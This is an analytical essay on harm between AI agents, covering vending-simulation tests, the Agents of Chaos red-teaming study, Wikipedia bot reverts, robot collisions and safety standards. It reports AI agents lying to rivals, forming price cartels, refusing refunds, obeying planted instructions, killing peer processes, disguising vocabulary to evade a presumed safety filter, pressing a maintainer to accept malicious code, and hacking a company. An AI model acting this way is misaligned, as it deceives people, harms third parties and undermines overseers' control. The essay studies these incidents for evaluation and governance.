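Sol deceived its rivals and they lost trade, so this counts as harm between agents by the tests set out earlier. But Sol broke a promise to overcharge customers, and a regulator would hardly want to protect a cartel from its own members. The same problem affects any report of broken promises. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents. How much that matters depends on how many of those agreements were honest trades and how many were price-fixing deals.

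The harm to customers was clearer. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It also invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers. Only the broken deals were harm between rival agents, though headlines about a ruthless AI tend to combine all these behaviors.

A single round is thin evidence, and the instruction was to make more money than the other models, which rewards an agent for its rivals' losses as much as for its own gains. A firm that told its purchasing agent to get a fair price and keep its suppliers happy would presumably see less of this. Andon Labs is independent of the developers, though not remote from them, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes a section on its testing. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it has run on it.)

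Successive Claude models have behaved quite differently in these simulations. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic trained it in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that Anthropic came to suspect this training and left it out of Opus 4.8, and that the behaviour disappeared.

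Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still took part in price cartels, although less than earlier models did, and that it made less money. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi also noted that it had become somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations, probably because of missing training. The earlier behavior returned in the next model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that it was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

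If Anthropic's explanation is right, developers face a trade-off, because training that makes an agent hard to exploit may also teach it to exploit others. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Anthropic presumably changed other things between one model and the next. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether they received this training. The test would be worth running because developers have a commercial reason to want agents that don't get cheated.

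### Live agents and their owners

Simulations leave out most of the mess of ordinary use. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents for *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The agents ran around the clock and had their own email accounts, files, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

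The paper describes eleven main case studies, the last of which took place after the two weeks. Most of the damage fell on owners or on other people, as a list of the cases makes clear:

| Case | What happened | Who bore the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret | Its owner |
| 2 | Agents obeyed strangers, and one handed over 124 email records | Owners and their correspondents |
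| 3 | An agent disclosed bank, medical and identity details from an email | Its owner (fictional) |
| 4 | Two agents kept answering each other for about an hour | Their owner, through wasted computing |
| 5 | A stranger's large attachments brought down an email server | The owner |
| 6 | A model provider's system cut off answers on political topics | The user |
| 7 | A researcher shamed an agent into deleting records and falling silent | The agent's other users |
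| 8 | A researcher posed as the owner and had an agent wipe its files | The owner |
| 9 | One agent taught another to download research papers | Nobody |
| 10 | Planted instructions led an agent to try to shut other agents down | Other agents and their owner |
| 11 | An agent spread a false accusation against an invented man | The man, had he existed, and those misled |

Case 10 is the clearest example of one agent acting against another. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and he added "holidays" that prescribed how Ash should behave, including one that told it to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails to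 an agent called Flux. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

In case 4, a researcher told Ash and Flux each to respond whenever the other posted a message. They went on for about an hour before stopping by themselves. Neither harmed the other much, but they used computing that their owner paid for, and Flux set up a background program to check for new messages indefinitely.

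Both cases began with a person who wanted to see something go wrong. Ash and Flux apparently had the same owner, so no rival firm lost anything. The harm between agents here was mostly a way for an outsider to harm an owner, and security specialists would describe it that way. A smaller incident happened without anyone prompting it. After Ash posted online about its email mishap, an agent from outside the lab put it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, although it had stolen nothing. A trading agent could lose business over a false accusation like that if other agents relied on the list.

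The agents also sometimes protected each other. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was using the same trick on both of them, and Mira announced it would stop complying. But the researchers found no record of this new policy in Mira's memory, so it may not have lasted. In another trial, an agent refused to publish a message with hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents that read it.

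Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, so they didn't try to estimate how often agents fail. They also went against the safety guidance for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, by letting untrusted people talk to the agents directly. The study is therefore good evidence that these weaknesses exist in badly protected agents, but much weaker evidence about well-protected ones. It provides no evidence that agents left to themselves attack other agents.

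### Why testing agents one at a time isn't enough

A regulator may not be able to tell whether agents are safe together by testing each one alone, even if every agent is honest. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in almost every case. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models managed only 17% to 36%. The agents in these groups failed to share what they knew or to take each other's information seriously enough, and no test of a single agent would have revealed this.

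Developers' main safety checks also tend to test for harm to people. For the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic ran about 2,900 automated investigations of each model, in which another AI model tried to draw out bad behaviour and then scored what it saw. One score, "user deception", covers only deception of human users, so an agent that was honest with its user but lied to every other agent could get a perfect mark. TechFeed reports that Anthropic announced Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, only days before news of the broken deals in the Arena. Both reports could be true if Anthropic measured deception in the same way for Opus 5.

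Some desirable properties of single agents don't carry over to groups. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can be impossible to correct as a group. He also cites research by Makins and colleagues on how a monitor that watches one agent at a time can miss a harmful job if someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different agent.

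Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on an early version of the game project, 18 of them chose the same name for their piece of the code. That clash was trivial, but the same tendency led to millions of useless requests in the job queue. Checking for a free slot was sensible for each agent, and would have been harmless if only one had done it.

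A test of a single agent can include other agents if the testers write scripts for them, as in the lying-scout test. Anderson accepts that such tests could in theory draw out much of the same worrying behaviour from an individual agent. Scripts take little effort to write and make it easy to repeat a test exactly, but they contain only the responses the testers thought of. In the turf war, each agent's sabotage was partly a response to what the others had just done, and some of the settlements, such as the tournaments, would have been hard to predict.

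Tests with several real agents are still rare in system cards. Anderson counts only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests in the Opus 5 card. He slightly undercounts, because the Mythos 5 card also lists versions of the basic tests. In both cards, Anthropic groups these tests with its capability measures. They are multi-agent versions of a web-search test and a programming test, so they mainly show how much agents can get done together and don't show how an agent behaves when another is in its way.

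The computation required is part of the reason. TechFeed puts a single run of the ordinary vending test at 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so an Arena run with three models might need up to 300 million. There are also too many combinations to test. Ten models can form 120 groups of three, not counting groups with copies of the same model, and each group might behave differently with another task or set of permissions. Testers will have to choose a few situations that resemble real use, so they need to know which conflicts agents get into outside staged tests.

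## Finding cases among software agents in use

Records of agents at work are the obvious place to look for conflicts that nobody staged. Edit histories, server logs and lists of cancelled orders all show one agent undoing or blocking what another did, but they seldom show whether this did any harm. Someone who collects incidents should therefore ask the same five questions about each one:

1. Who acted? The answer should name the agent and, if possible, its principal.
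2. Which agent did this damage, and how? If no agent lost anything that it needed for its task, the incident isn't harm between agents, however hostile it looks.
3. Did the two agents act for different principals? If not, one owner bears the loss and can usually fix the cause.
4. What did the people behind the agents lose? Sales, working hours and data all count, and so do losses to bystanders.
5. Did anyone intend it? An agent may try to stop another agent although no person wanted that, so it helps to record what the people wanted separately from what the agent was trying to do.

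For the false orders at the parts shop, the answers are, in order, the rival's buying agent, the selling agent, yes, up to £600 plus some delays for customers, and unknown, because the rival's owner may have asked for the trick or may only have told the agent to win more business. The last answer can stay unknown, but a case should count as confirmed only if there is evidence for the first four. Otherwise it may be a rumour, a person's prank or a fault in a single program.

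The first question can be the hardest. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that two parties each hold part of the evidence. The owner of the damaged system can see the incoming requests but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the agent's language model logs every exchange with the model by customer account, but can't easily tell which customer's sessions caused the trouble.

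Their remedy is to plant a canary, a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read and pass on to its model. The shop could put an unusual reference code in its order confirmations. An authorised body, such as the police, would then ask the model companies to search a few minutes of their logs for that code, and the account where it turned up would be the buying agent's. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's owner made no effort to hide. A determined owner could strip out odd codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tried canaries built into content that the agent needs. Neither kind of canary helps if the owner runs the model on their own computers.

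### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia is one of the easiest places to answer these questions. Its editing bots are programs that repair links, remove vandalism and do other chores. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. They follow fixed rules and are much simpler than recent agents, but they work for months without step-by-step direction, and many different people own them. Each bot normally has its own account, and anyone can look up the history of a page. On the English edition, a committee, the Bot Approvals Group, must approve a bot's task before it can edit articles, and the owner has to answer complaints.

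*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) used these records to measure how often bots undid each other's work in 13 language editions from 2001 to about 2010. It counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. A computer can find them by checking whether the text after an edit is identical to an older version.

To establish who acted and for whom, the researchers began with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, checked the accounts' user pages, and identified 1,549 bots that they could link to a human owner. They counted bots with the same owner as a single bot and dropped cases in which a bot and its owner reverted each other.

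Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. Reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", and thought the likely reason was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

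The paper's findings are milder than its title suggests. Bots made far more edits than people did, and a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. The gap between the Portuguese and German bots disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each group edited. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed it stopped after 2013, when Wikipedia began keeping those links in a central database, Wikidata.

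Taha Yasseri, a co-author, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots weren't competing. They followed the same rules and shared the goal of improving the encyclopedia, so their antagonism was surprising. The shared rules and goal could also have been a reason to doubt that the bots were antagonistic.

### What the bots were doing

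Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another from seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. They then examined individual cases, looking up what each bot's owner had built it to do, what permission the owner had, and what each edit changed.

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in about three weeks. Wikidata had just made the old links between Wikipedia's language editions unnecessary, and the Bot Approvals Group had given Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, permission to remove them. Other bots had maintained those links for years, but none of them needed the links any longer. The answer to the second question is therefore "none", and the incident is excluded, although a count that treated reverts as attacks would include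 it as an enormous one.

Another common pattern starts when people rename articles. A redirect is a page that forwards readers from one title to another. When an editor renames an article, its old redirects lead to another redirect instead of the article, and bots repair them. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations. Within five hours, a bot called Xqbot had repaired one of the redirects. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot repaired the same redirect, restoring exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced. By the usual measure, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But both bots were running the same open-source code to do the same job, so any disagreement was between the two editors over the spaces in the title.

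Geiger and Halfaker couldn't read hundreds of thousands of cases, so they sorted the rest by the short summaries that bots attach to their edits. They wrote more than 60 patterns to match the summaries of particular chores, and checked random samples by hand to make sure each pattern caught the right edits. Work on redirects and on links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts on articles, and at most 4% were genuine conflicts.

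For a closer estimate, they left out the routine chores and counted only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit, from pairs of bots that had clashed more than once on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots were more likely than people to return each other's reverts, while Geiger and Halfaker later found that 93.9% of the reverts on articles got no response from the other bot. Both findings can be right because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted all the reverts between two bots across a whole edition, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. Two link-repairing bots may undo each other's work on hundreds of pages without ever responding to a revert on the same page. Most people wouldn't call that a fight, so counting by page is the better way to find fights.

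Geiger and Halfaker weren't neutral, since each had been contributing to Wikipedia for over ten years and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. They admit that they know the English edition best and have probably missed conflicts elsewhere. Still, they published their code and data, and their account is more convincing than the first study's because it explains what the bots were doing. The first study probably counted reverts accurately, but those counts don't measure how often bots fought.

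### Real fights and how to count them

Some of the conflicts between Wikipedia bots were real. In July 2016, a bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. Another bot, AnomieBOT, repaired broken references. The two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic.

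CyberBot II kept undoing the work of AnomieBOT, which had a different owner. Readers of the affected pages went without some working references, and the owners lost a little time. Nobody intended this, and CyberBot II's owner quickly switched the bot off and fixed it once people complained. The case was therefore one of harm between agents with different principals, but on a tiny scale.

In a slower and much longer conflict, Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and wrote each link in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed, which suggests it mattered little to readers. In a third case, an administrator renamed a category but updated the instructions for only one of two bots, so the bots moved the same pages back and forth until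 one of their owners noticed.

Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedia's editors hadn't already noticed and resolved. Reverts of one bot by another made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles. If at most 4% of those reverts were conflicts, no more than about one in 2,500 bot edits to articles was part of a conflict.

The logs of newer agents are easy to misread in the same way. Busy servers routinely shut down stalled programs, online shops cancel unpaid reservations, and full queues reject requests. Counting each of these events as one agent attacking another would produce an alarming total, made up mostly of routine operations. Before such a count is published, someone who knows the system should read a random sample of the events and estimate what share did any damage. A random sample of 1,000 of the reverts on Wikipedia articles would be expected to include at most 40 from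 real conflicts, and perhaps only 5.

Searching for retaliation, the method behind the closer estimate, finds mutual conflicts but misses one-sided harm. The selling agent in the parts shop never retaliated. A log would show four hundred lapsed reservations, indistinguishable from those that indecisive customers might leave in a morning.

An agent's description of its work can also mislead. While CyberBot II was deleting references, it kept labelling its edits "Rescuing 1 sources". The label was part of its code, not an attempt to hide the deletions. A language-model agent can write a new explanation for each action, and in Anthropic's conflict test some agents deliberately disguised their harmful code. Checking what changed is safer than relying on the agent's description.

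### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic doesn't describe the behaviour in deployment that inspired its conflict test. The best candidate is a case in its June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The software running Mythos 5 agents on maths problems accidentally started some of them in the same folder, so they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call a service.

Many of the agents shut down the ones they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their programs' names or launched decoys, and some wrote scripts that kept killing duplicates. This closely resembles the behaviour in the test, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two, and the maths work may not be what it meant by real-world deployment.

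Some of the agents also wrongly believed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and killing their programs whenever it found certain keywords, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An investigator who relied on the agents' notes to establish who had acted would have blamed a nonexistent filter.

On the five questions, the Mythos 5 agents were both the attackers and the damaged parties. They apparently all worked for Anthropic, which presumably lost some computing time and progress on the problems, though it didn't report how much. No person intended the fight. The incident is good evidence that an ordinary setup mistake can lead agents to turn on each other outside a scenario designed to produce conflict. It isn't a case of one firm's agent harming another's, and Anthropic described it as the only instance of its kind it had observed.

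The false accusation against Ash, the laboratory agent that an outside agent listed for "arrest", comes closer to a clash between different principals. But Ash was part of a study and had no business to lose, so the answer to the fourth question is probably "nothing".

Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, could produce many more cases. Shapira and colleagues put the number of agents that registered soon after it opened at 2.6 million, and any post there could contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read it. But the posts alone don't answer the five questions. Registering an agent doesn't establish who owns it, and one person may register a great many. Showing that a hostile post did damage requires the logs of an agent that read it and then acted against its owner's interests, and the owner normally holds those logs. Until owners release them, claims about attacks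 among agents on Moltbook are best treated as claims about attempts.

Marketplaces where agents deal with each other have a similar problem. Suppose a buying agent questions a seller's assistant until it reveals its system prompt, the standing instructions from its owner, which include the lowest price the seller will accept. Chocron and colleagues list probing for system prompts among the deliberate harms agents can do. The seller can read the questions afterwards, but can't tell whose agent asked them. If the questions were polite enough, the seller may never review them and will attribute the low price to tough negotiation. Confirmed cases from marketplaces would therefore be hard to collect even if the practice were common.

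Shared code repositories have produced clearer incidents, but the best-known recent one targeted a person. In August 2026, as Anderson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during security testing. It had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. None of these agents damaged another, so the incident fails the second question. The shared accounts also make the first question harder to answer in future cases, because an account used by several agents doesn't identify any one of them.

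In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were also cooperating to harm an outsider, and they shared their methods on a hidden message board.

Confirmed cases of harm between agents are therefore very few. Leaving robots aside, the best documented are Wikipedia's genuine bot fights, which did little harm beyond wasting some volunteers' time. Among agents built on language models, the maths agents seem to be the only well-described case in which agents damaged each other without anyone staging it. In none of these cases did one firm's language-model agent damage another firm's agent and cost that firm money, although prosecutors have pursued cases over losses suffered by simpler trading bots.

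### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents might fill the gap. The best known is probably run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It sorts news reports about AI into incidents, in which harm has happened, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, deals directly with harm of this kind. It covers research from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere in which interacting agents caused "system destruction, cyberattacks, and resource exhaustion" during adversarial testing. The monitor classed the report as a hazard because it described potential and demonstrated risks but no harm in actual use.

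This rule sensibly keeps staged results apart from real losses. But it also means that anyone who searches the monitor for agents harming agents and counts the results may be counting news coverage of experiments. The entry's explanation is labelled "AI generated", and the page carries a warning not to present its contents as the OECD's official view. Researchers should treat such a classification as a first sorting and read the original report.

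The entry has fields for the industries concerned, the affected stakeholders, the types of harm and the AI system's task. It lists the general public and business as stakeholders, and economic or property harm and harm to the public interest as types. It has no field for a damaged agent. If the parts shop's loss reached the monitor, it would probably appear as economic harm to a business, just as it would if a person had tricked the owner over the phone. Anyone looking for it would have to read the description, which would help only if the news story had mentioned the selling agent.

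The AI Incident Database, another public collection, records the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties of each incident. An editor could enter an agent as a harmed party, but the entry wouldn't separate the agent's losses from its owner's, which is necessary to answer the second and fourth questions.

Most of these lists depend on what journalists hear about or companies choose to publish. The reports this leaves out are a bigger problem than the missing fields, which would be easy to add. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an AI agent search public documents for individual incidents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 with enough detail, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared only two more, anonymously.

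METR's list depends on what companies disclose, so Anthropic's seven-eighths share doesn't show that its agents cause that much of the trouble. Anthropic publishes long system cards, and a company that published nothing would have no cases on the list. The maths agents are also publicly known because of disclosure.

Most firms have little reason to report such incidents to outsiders. Suppose two agents at an insurance company overwrite each other's files overnight. In the morning an engineer restores a backup and gives each agent its own folder. The company has lost a night's work and some computing time. No customer notices, so nobody complains, no newspaper covers it and no incident database records it. But a hundred companies using the same product might have the same problem, and each would think it was the only one.

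Losses between firms can stay hidden too. A shop owner whose agent performs poorly one day may blame the software, the season or the price. An owner who suspects a rival may still keep quiet, because going public means admitting that a stranger's program could tie up the shop's stock. The owner also can't tell whom to accuse without the name of the account behind the orders.

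## Assessing harm involving robots

Damage between robots is harder to conceal than two overwritten folders. Fifteen fire engines responded when three robots collided in a warehouse in south-east London in July 2021.

When an agent has a body, other agents can damage it physically, often irreversibly. A backup can restore a delivery robot's software, but not its crushed wheel or the food it was carrying. Robots also share space with people unconnected to either robot's owner, and a collision can hurt them before anyone can intervene. But a robot can only hit what it can reach, while a software agent can send false orders to a thousand shops in a morning. Network connections weaken this limit, because whoever controls the network may be able to reach every robot on it.

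People intend the damage done by weapons built to destroy other machines, such as drones that ram enemy drones, and the law of war governs it. A decision is still needed on cases in which a robot is wrecked by accident or for ordinary criminal or commercial reasons.

### Two collisions

The London warehouse, in Erith, belonged to the online grocer Ocado. Its robots drive on top of a large grid of storage bins and lift out groceries. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that a collision of three robots caused the fire, which damaged less than 1% of the grid and injured nobody. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff had to leave the building, and around 100 firefighters needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. The brigade was still investigating the cause when it published this,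 so the explanation is Ocado's own, but it is credible because a company has little to gain from blaming its own robots.

The loss was much larger than the damage to the grid suggests. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. The site handled up to 150,000 orders a week. Staff were delivering orders from it again after two days, but the first orders filled there didn't go out until the following week. Ocado's other warehouses filled some of the orders in the meantime. On 26 July, Ocado still expected to spend weeks restoring normal service. InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure* lists the fire among the reasons sales grew more slowly in the second half of 2021. It adds that Ocado has since upgraded its robots to prevent fires with the same cause.

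All three bots worked for Ocado, so this wasn't a clash between different principals. Ocado bore most of the loss and had a strong reason to fix the problem. But the fire also delayed online orders that the supermarket chain Morrisons filled from Erith, and firefighters spent a night in a burning building. Common ownership is therefore a poor reason to ignore a collision between robots, although it's often a good reason to ignore a clash between two programs. Ocado's larger fire, which destroyed its Andover warehouse in 2019, shouldn't be counted because an electrical fault started it.

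A collision in West Hollywood on 27 December 2024 involved two machines with different owners. A driverless Waymo taxi was turning right when it hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was trying to get up a kerb ramp. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), Waymo said the robot had moved into the turning lane just as the car arrived, and the car braked hard and hit it at 4 miles per hour. The two stayed stuck together for a minute and then left. Neither was damaged, and the taxi had no passenger.

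Serve also confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot, as was usual at crossings, so it isn't clear that two artificial agents were involved. The collision is listed in the public AI Incident Database as *Incident 881*, and it is a useful warning about what could happen at a higher speed. But the supervisor's control and the lack of harm to either agent are reasons for caution in counting it as a case of harm between agents.

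According to Waymo, its car correctly classified the robot it collided with as an inanimate object, and its software is more cautious around pedestrians and children. This is the right priority, but it means robots will probably give each other less room than they give people, and the car may be carrying a passenger.

### Bystanders on the same street

The worst injuries near delivery robots so far have involved human drivers. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a bus driver braked sharply but still hit the robot, and that up to nine people were hurt as standing passengers fell. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the vehicle and pedestrian signals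 lined up.

In January 2026, an ambulance with a patient on board collided with a robot from Coco Robotics in Hollywood. Nobody was injured, but a second ambulance had to take the patient the rest of the way, as CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) reports.

A person was driving in both cases, so neither is an example of harm between agents. But if a computer had been driving the bus, it would presumably also have had to brake, and the same passengers might have fallen. The collision would then have been between two robots, directly damaging only the delivery robot, which was dented, but indirectly injuring nine people. The repair cost is therefore a poor measure of how serious such a collision is.

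Summaries of these incidents need checking. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The machine-written explanation under the same entry instead refers to humanoid robots and to an article that describes no actual harm, so someone who relied on it would classify the cyclist's injuries as a hypothetical risk.

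### What safety standards count as harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51, published by two international standards organisations for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable.

A robot is property, so a wrecked robot counts as harm under this definition, even though the definition doesn't mention agents. The definition fits the parts shop's loss much less well, because the false orders didn't break anything. The owner lost sales and time, and it would be a stretch to call that property damage.

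Standards for particular machines often define harm more narrowly than the guide does. ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard on which the industrial robot standard builds, includes only physical injury or damage to health. If two robot arms smash each other in a locked, empty cell, the damage is harm under the guide but not under ISO 12100, so a factory can meet its safety duties without preventing such collisions.

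ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, covers other machines because they might harm workers. Its first part is for the robot's manufacturer and its second is for the installer. The installer has to assess the whole installation, including nearby conveyors, tools and other robots, because an arm that is safe alone can crush somebody against the machine next to it. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a security weakness could make a robot unsafe.

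ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, such as those that carry pallets around a factory. A truck must detect people in its path and stop in time, which is tested with objects that represent parts of a human body. A sensor that detects a leg will often detect another truck too, but only as a by-product. The standard also sets requirements for the areas where trucks drive, such as enough clearance to keep a person from being trapped. It is written for workplaces and doesn't cover the additional hazards of public areas, so a company can't simply apply it to a pavement.

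Damage to a robot is only property damage if it endangers nobody, no third party depends on what the robot was doing, and the robot is not a moral patient. Nobody has shown that any existing robot is a moral patient. If the Waymo taxi had broken the Serve robot's wheel, the two companies could have settled the repair bill between them. The same broken wheel on a hospital robot would be more than property damage if the robot was carrying blood samples or stopped in front of a fire door.

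Damage to other people's property can be equally mundane. In Chicago, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each drove through the glass of a bus shelter within a week of each other. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that nobody was hurt and that Coco promised to pay to repair the shelter its robot broke. If either robot had hit the other instead, a regulator would have had even less to do.

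### One traffic controller and many owners

Robots with one owner usually avoid each other because a central program plans their routes. A simple version divides the warehouse floor into squares and the day into short time slots. Before a cart moves, the controller books the squares it will cross, and it refuses any booking that would cause a collision. Write p<sub>A</sub>(t) for the square that cart A occupies in slot t. The controller must prevent two things for every pair of carts A and B:

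- Both carts are in the same square at once, so that p<sub>A</sub>(t) = p<sub>B</sub>(t).
- The carts swap squares, so that p<sub>A</sub>(t+1) = p<sub>B</sub>(t) and p<sub>B</sub>(t+1) = p<sub>A</sub>(t). They never share a square in the timetable, but they meet head-on between slots.

If a booking fails, the cart waits or takes another route. The controller must also avoid deadlocks, in which several carts each wait for a square that another one occupies. When a cart breaks down, the controller can close the squares around it and send the others elsewhere.

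All of this depends on the controller's record of where the carts are being correct. A worn wheel or a lost radio signal can make a perfect timetable useless, so carts also need their own sensors and brakes. Three of Ocado's bots collided even though they had a central controller, and Ocado didn't explain why in its statement.

Delivery robots from different companies have no shared timetable for using the pavement. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes Serve and Coco operating in Chicago under the same city pilot programme, but that permission doesn't give either company's controller any power over the other's robots. To share a timetable, each company would have to reveal where its robots are going, and therefore where its customers are. They would also need a common map and a rule for which robot waits, and each company would prefer the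 other's robots to wait. The timetable still wouldn't include pedestrians or dogs.

Companies can make arrangements with each other. Waymo and Serve told TechCrunch that they were in touch to avoid another collision. This gets harder with more companies, because two operators need only one agreement, while ten would need 45 if each pair made its own. Private rules can also clash, as they did for the two simulated drivers that had learned to make way for emergency vehicles on different sides. Two delivery companies could easily choose different sides for passing, and the conflict would appear only when their robots met.

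Hospitals are somewhere in between. A cleaning robot, a drug cart and a linen robot may come from three suppliers and have separate controllers, but all need the same lift. One technical remedy is VDA 5050, a common interface from the German car industry that lets one control program direct trucks from different makers. Another is Open-RMF, free software whose early development involved hospitals in Singapore. It passes information between separate fleets and decides which robot uses a lift or corridor first.

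Both work best when somebody has the authority to impose them. A hospital controls its building, so it can refuse to buy a robot that won't connect, but the owner of a corner shop can't impose that requirement on the robots that pass outside. The main thing missing on pavements is therefore a person or body in charge, which better software alone wouldn't supply.

### False commands and wrong maps

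A software agent can damage a robot remotely, most simply by sending it a command that it shouldn't accept. In 2026, a researcher at the security company Claroty reported a flaw in PolyScope 5, the operating system of robot arms made by Universal Robots. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that anyone who could reach a certain service could run commands on the robot's controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

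To exploit the flaw, an attacker would need access to the factory's network, and the service would have to be switched on. Universal Robots has released a fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. The scenario still matters for agents because a company might well give a scheduling agent access to the same network, and anyone who hijacked that agent would already be past the firewall.

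*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), an audit of a four-legged robot called the Unitree Go2, found a similar weakness that could let any app on the same device send the robot forged commands through a local relay. The audit also found that the robot's language-based safety checks were inconsistent across languages. A request the robot should refuse could get through in another language, and an agent that can translate could easily try several.

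Wrong information is harder to notice than a forged command. If a maintenance agent marks a warehouse aisle as clear while a broken cart is blocking it, the next cart receives a valid route from the proper controller and drives into the obstacle. Its log shows that it worked correctly, so an investigator has to find out who changed the map. A corrupted schedule can also cause a crash by sending two robots to the same loading bay. Sensors that stop a robot regardless of its map would prevent most of the crashes, but not the delays.

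In laboratories, a bad schedule could do more harm than a crash. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical group of agents that run an experiment with dangerous pathogens and accidentally release them because they disagree about how to follow biosafety rules. This thought experiment leaves out the physical barriers that laboratories have, but it shows that the equipment two agents share may matter more than either agent.

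Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and related software. Of the 1,134 weaknesses assessed, 897 could be exploited over a network or from nearby, without touching the machine. Of the 255 records about robots specifically, 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group behind the database thought that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own judgement. These figures don't show how many attacks have taken place.

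### A flaw that could spread from robot to robot

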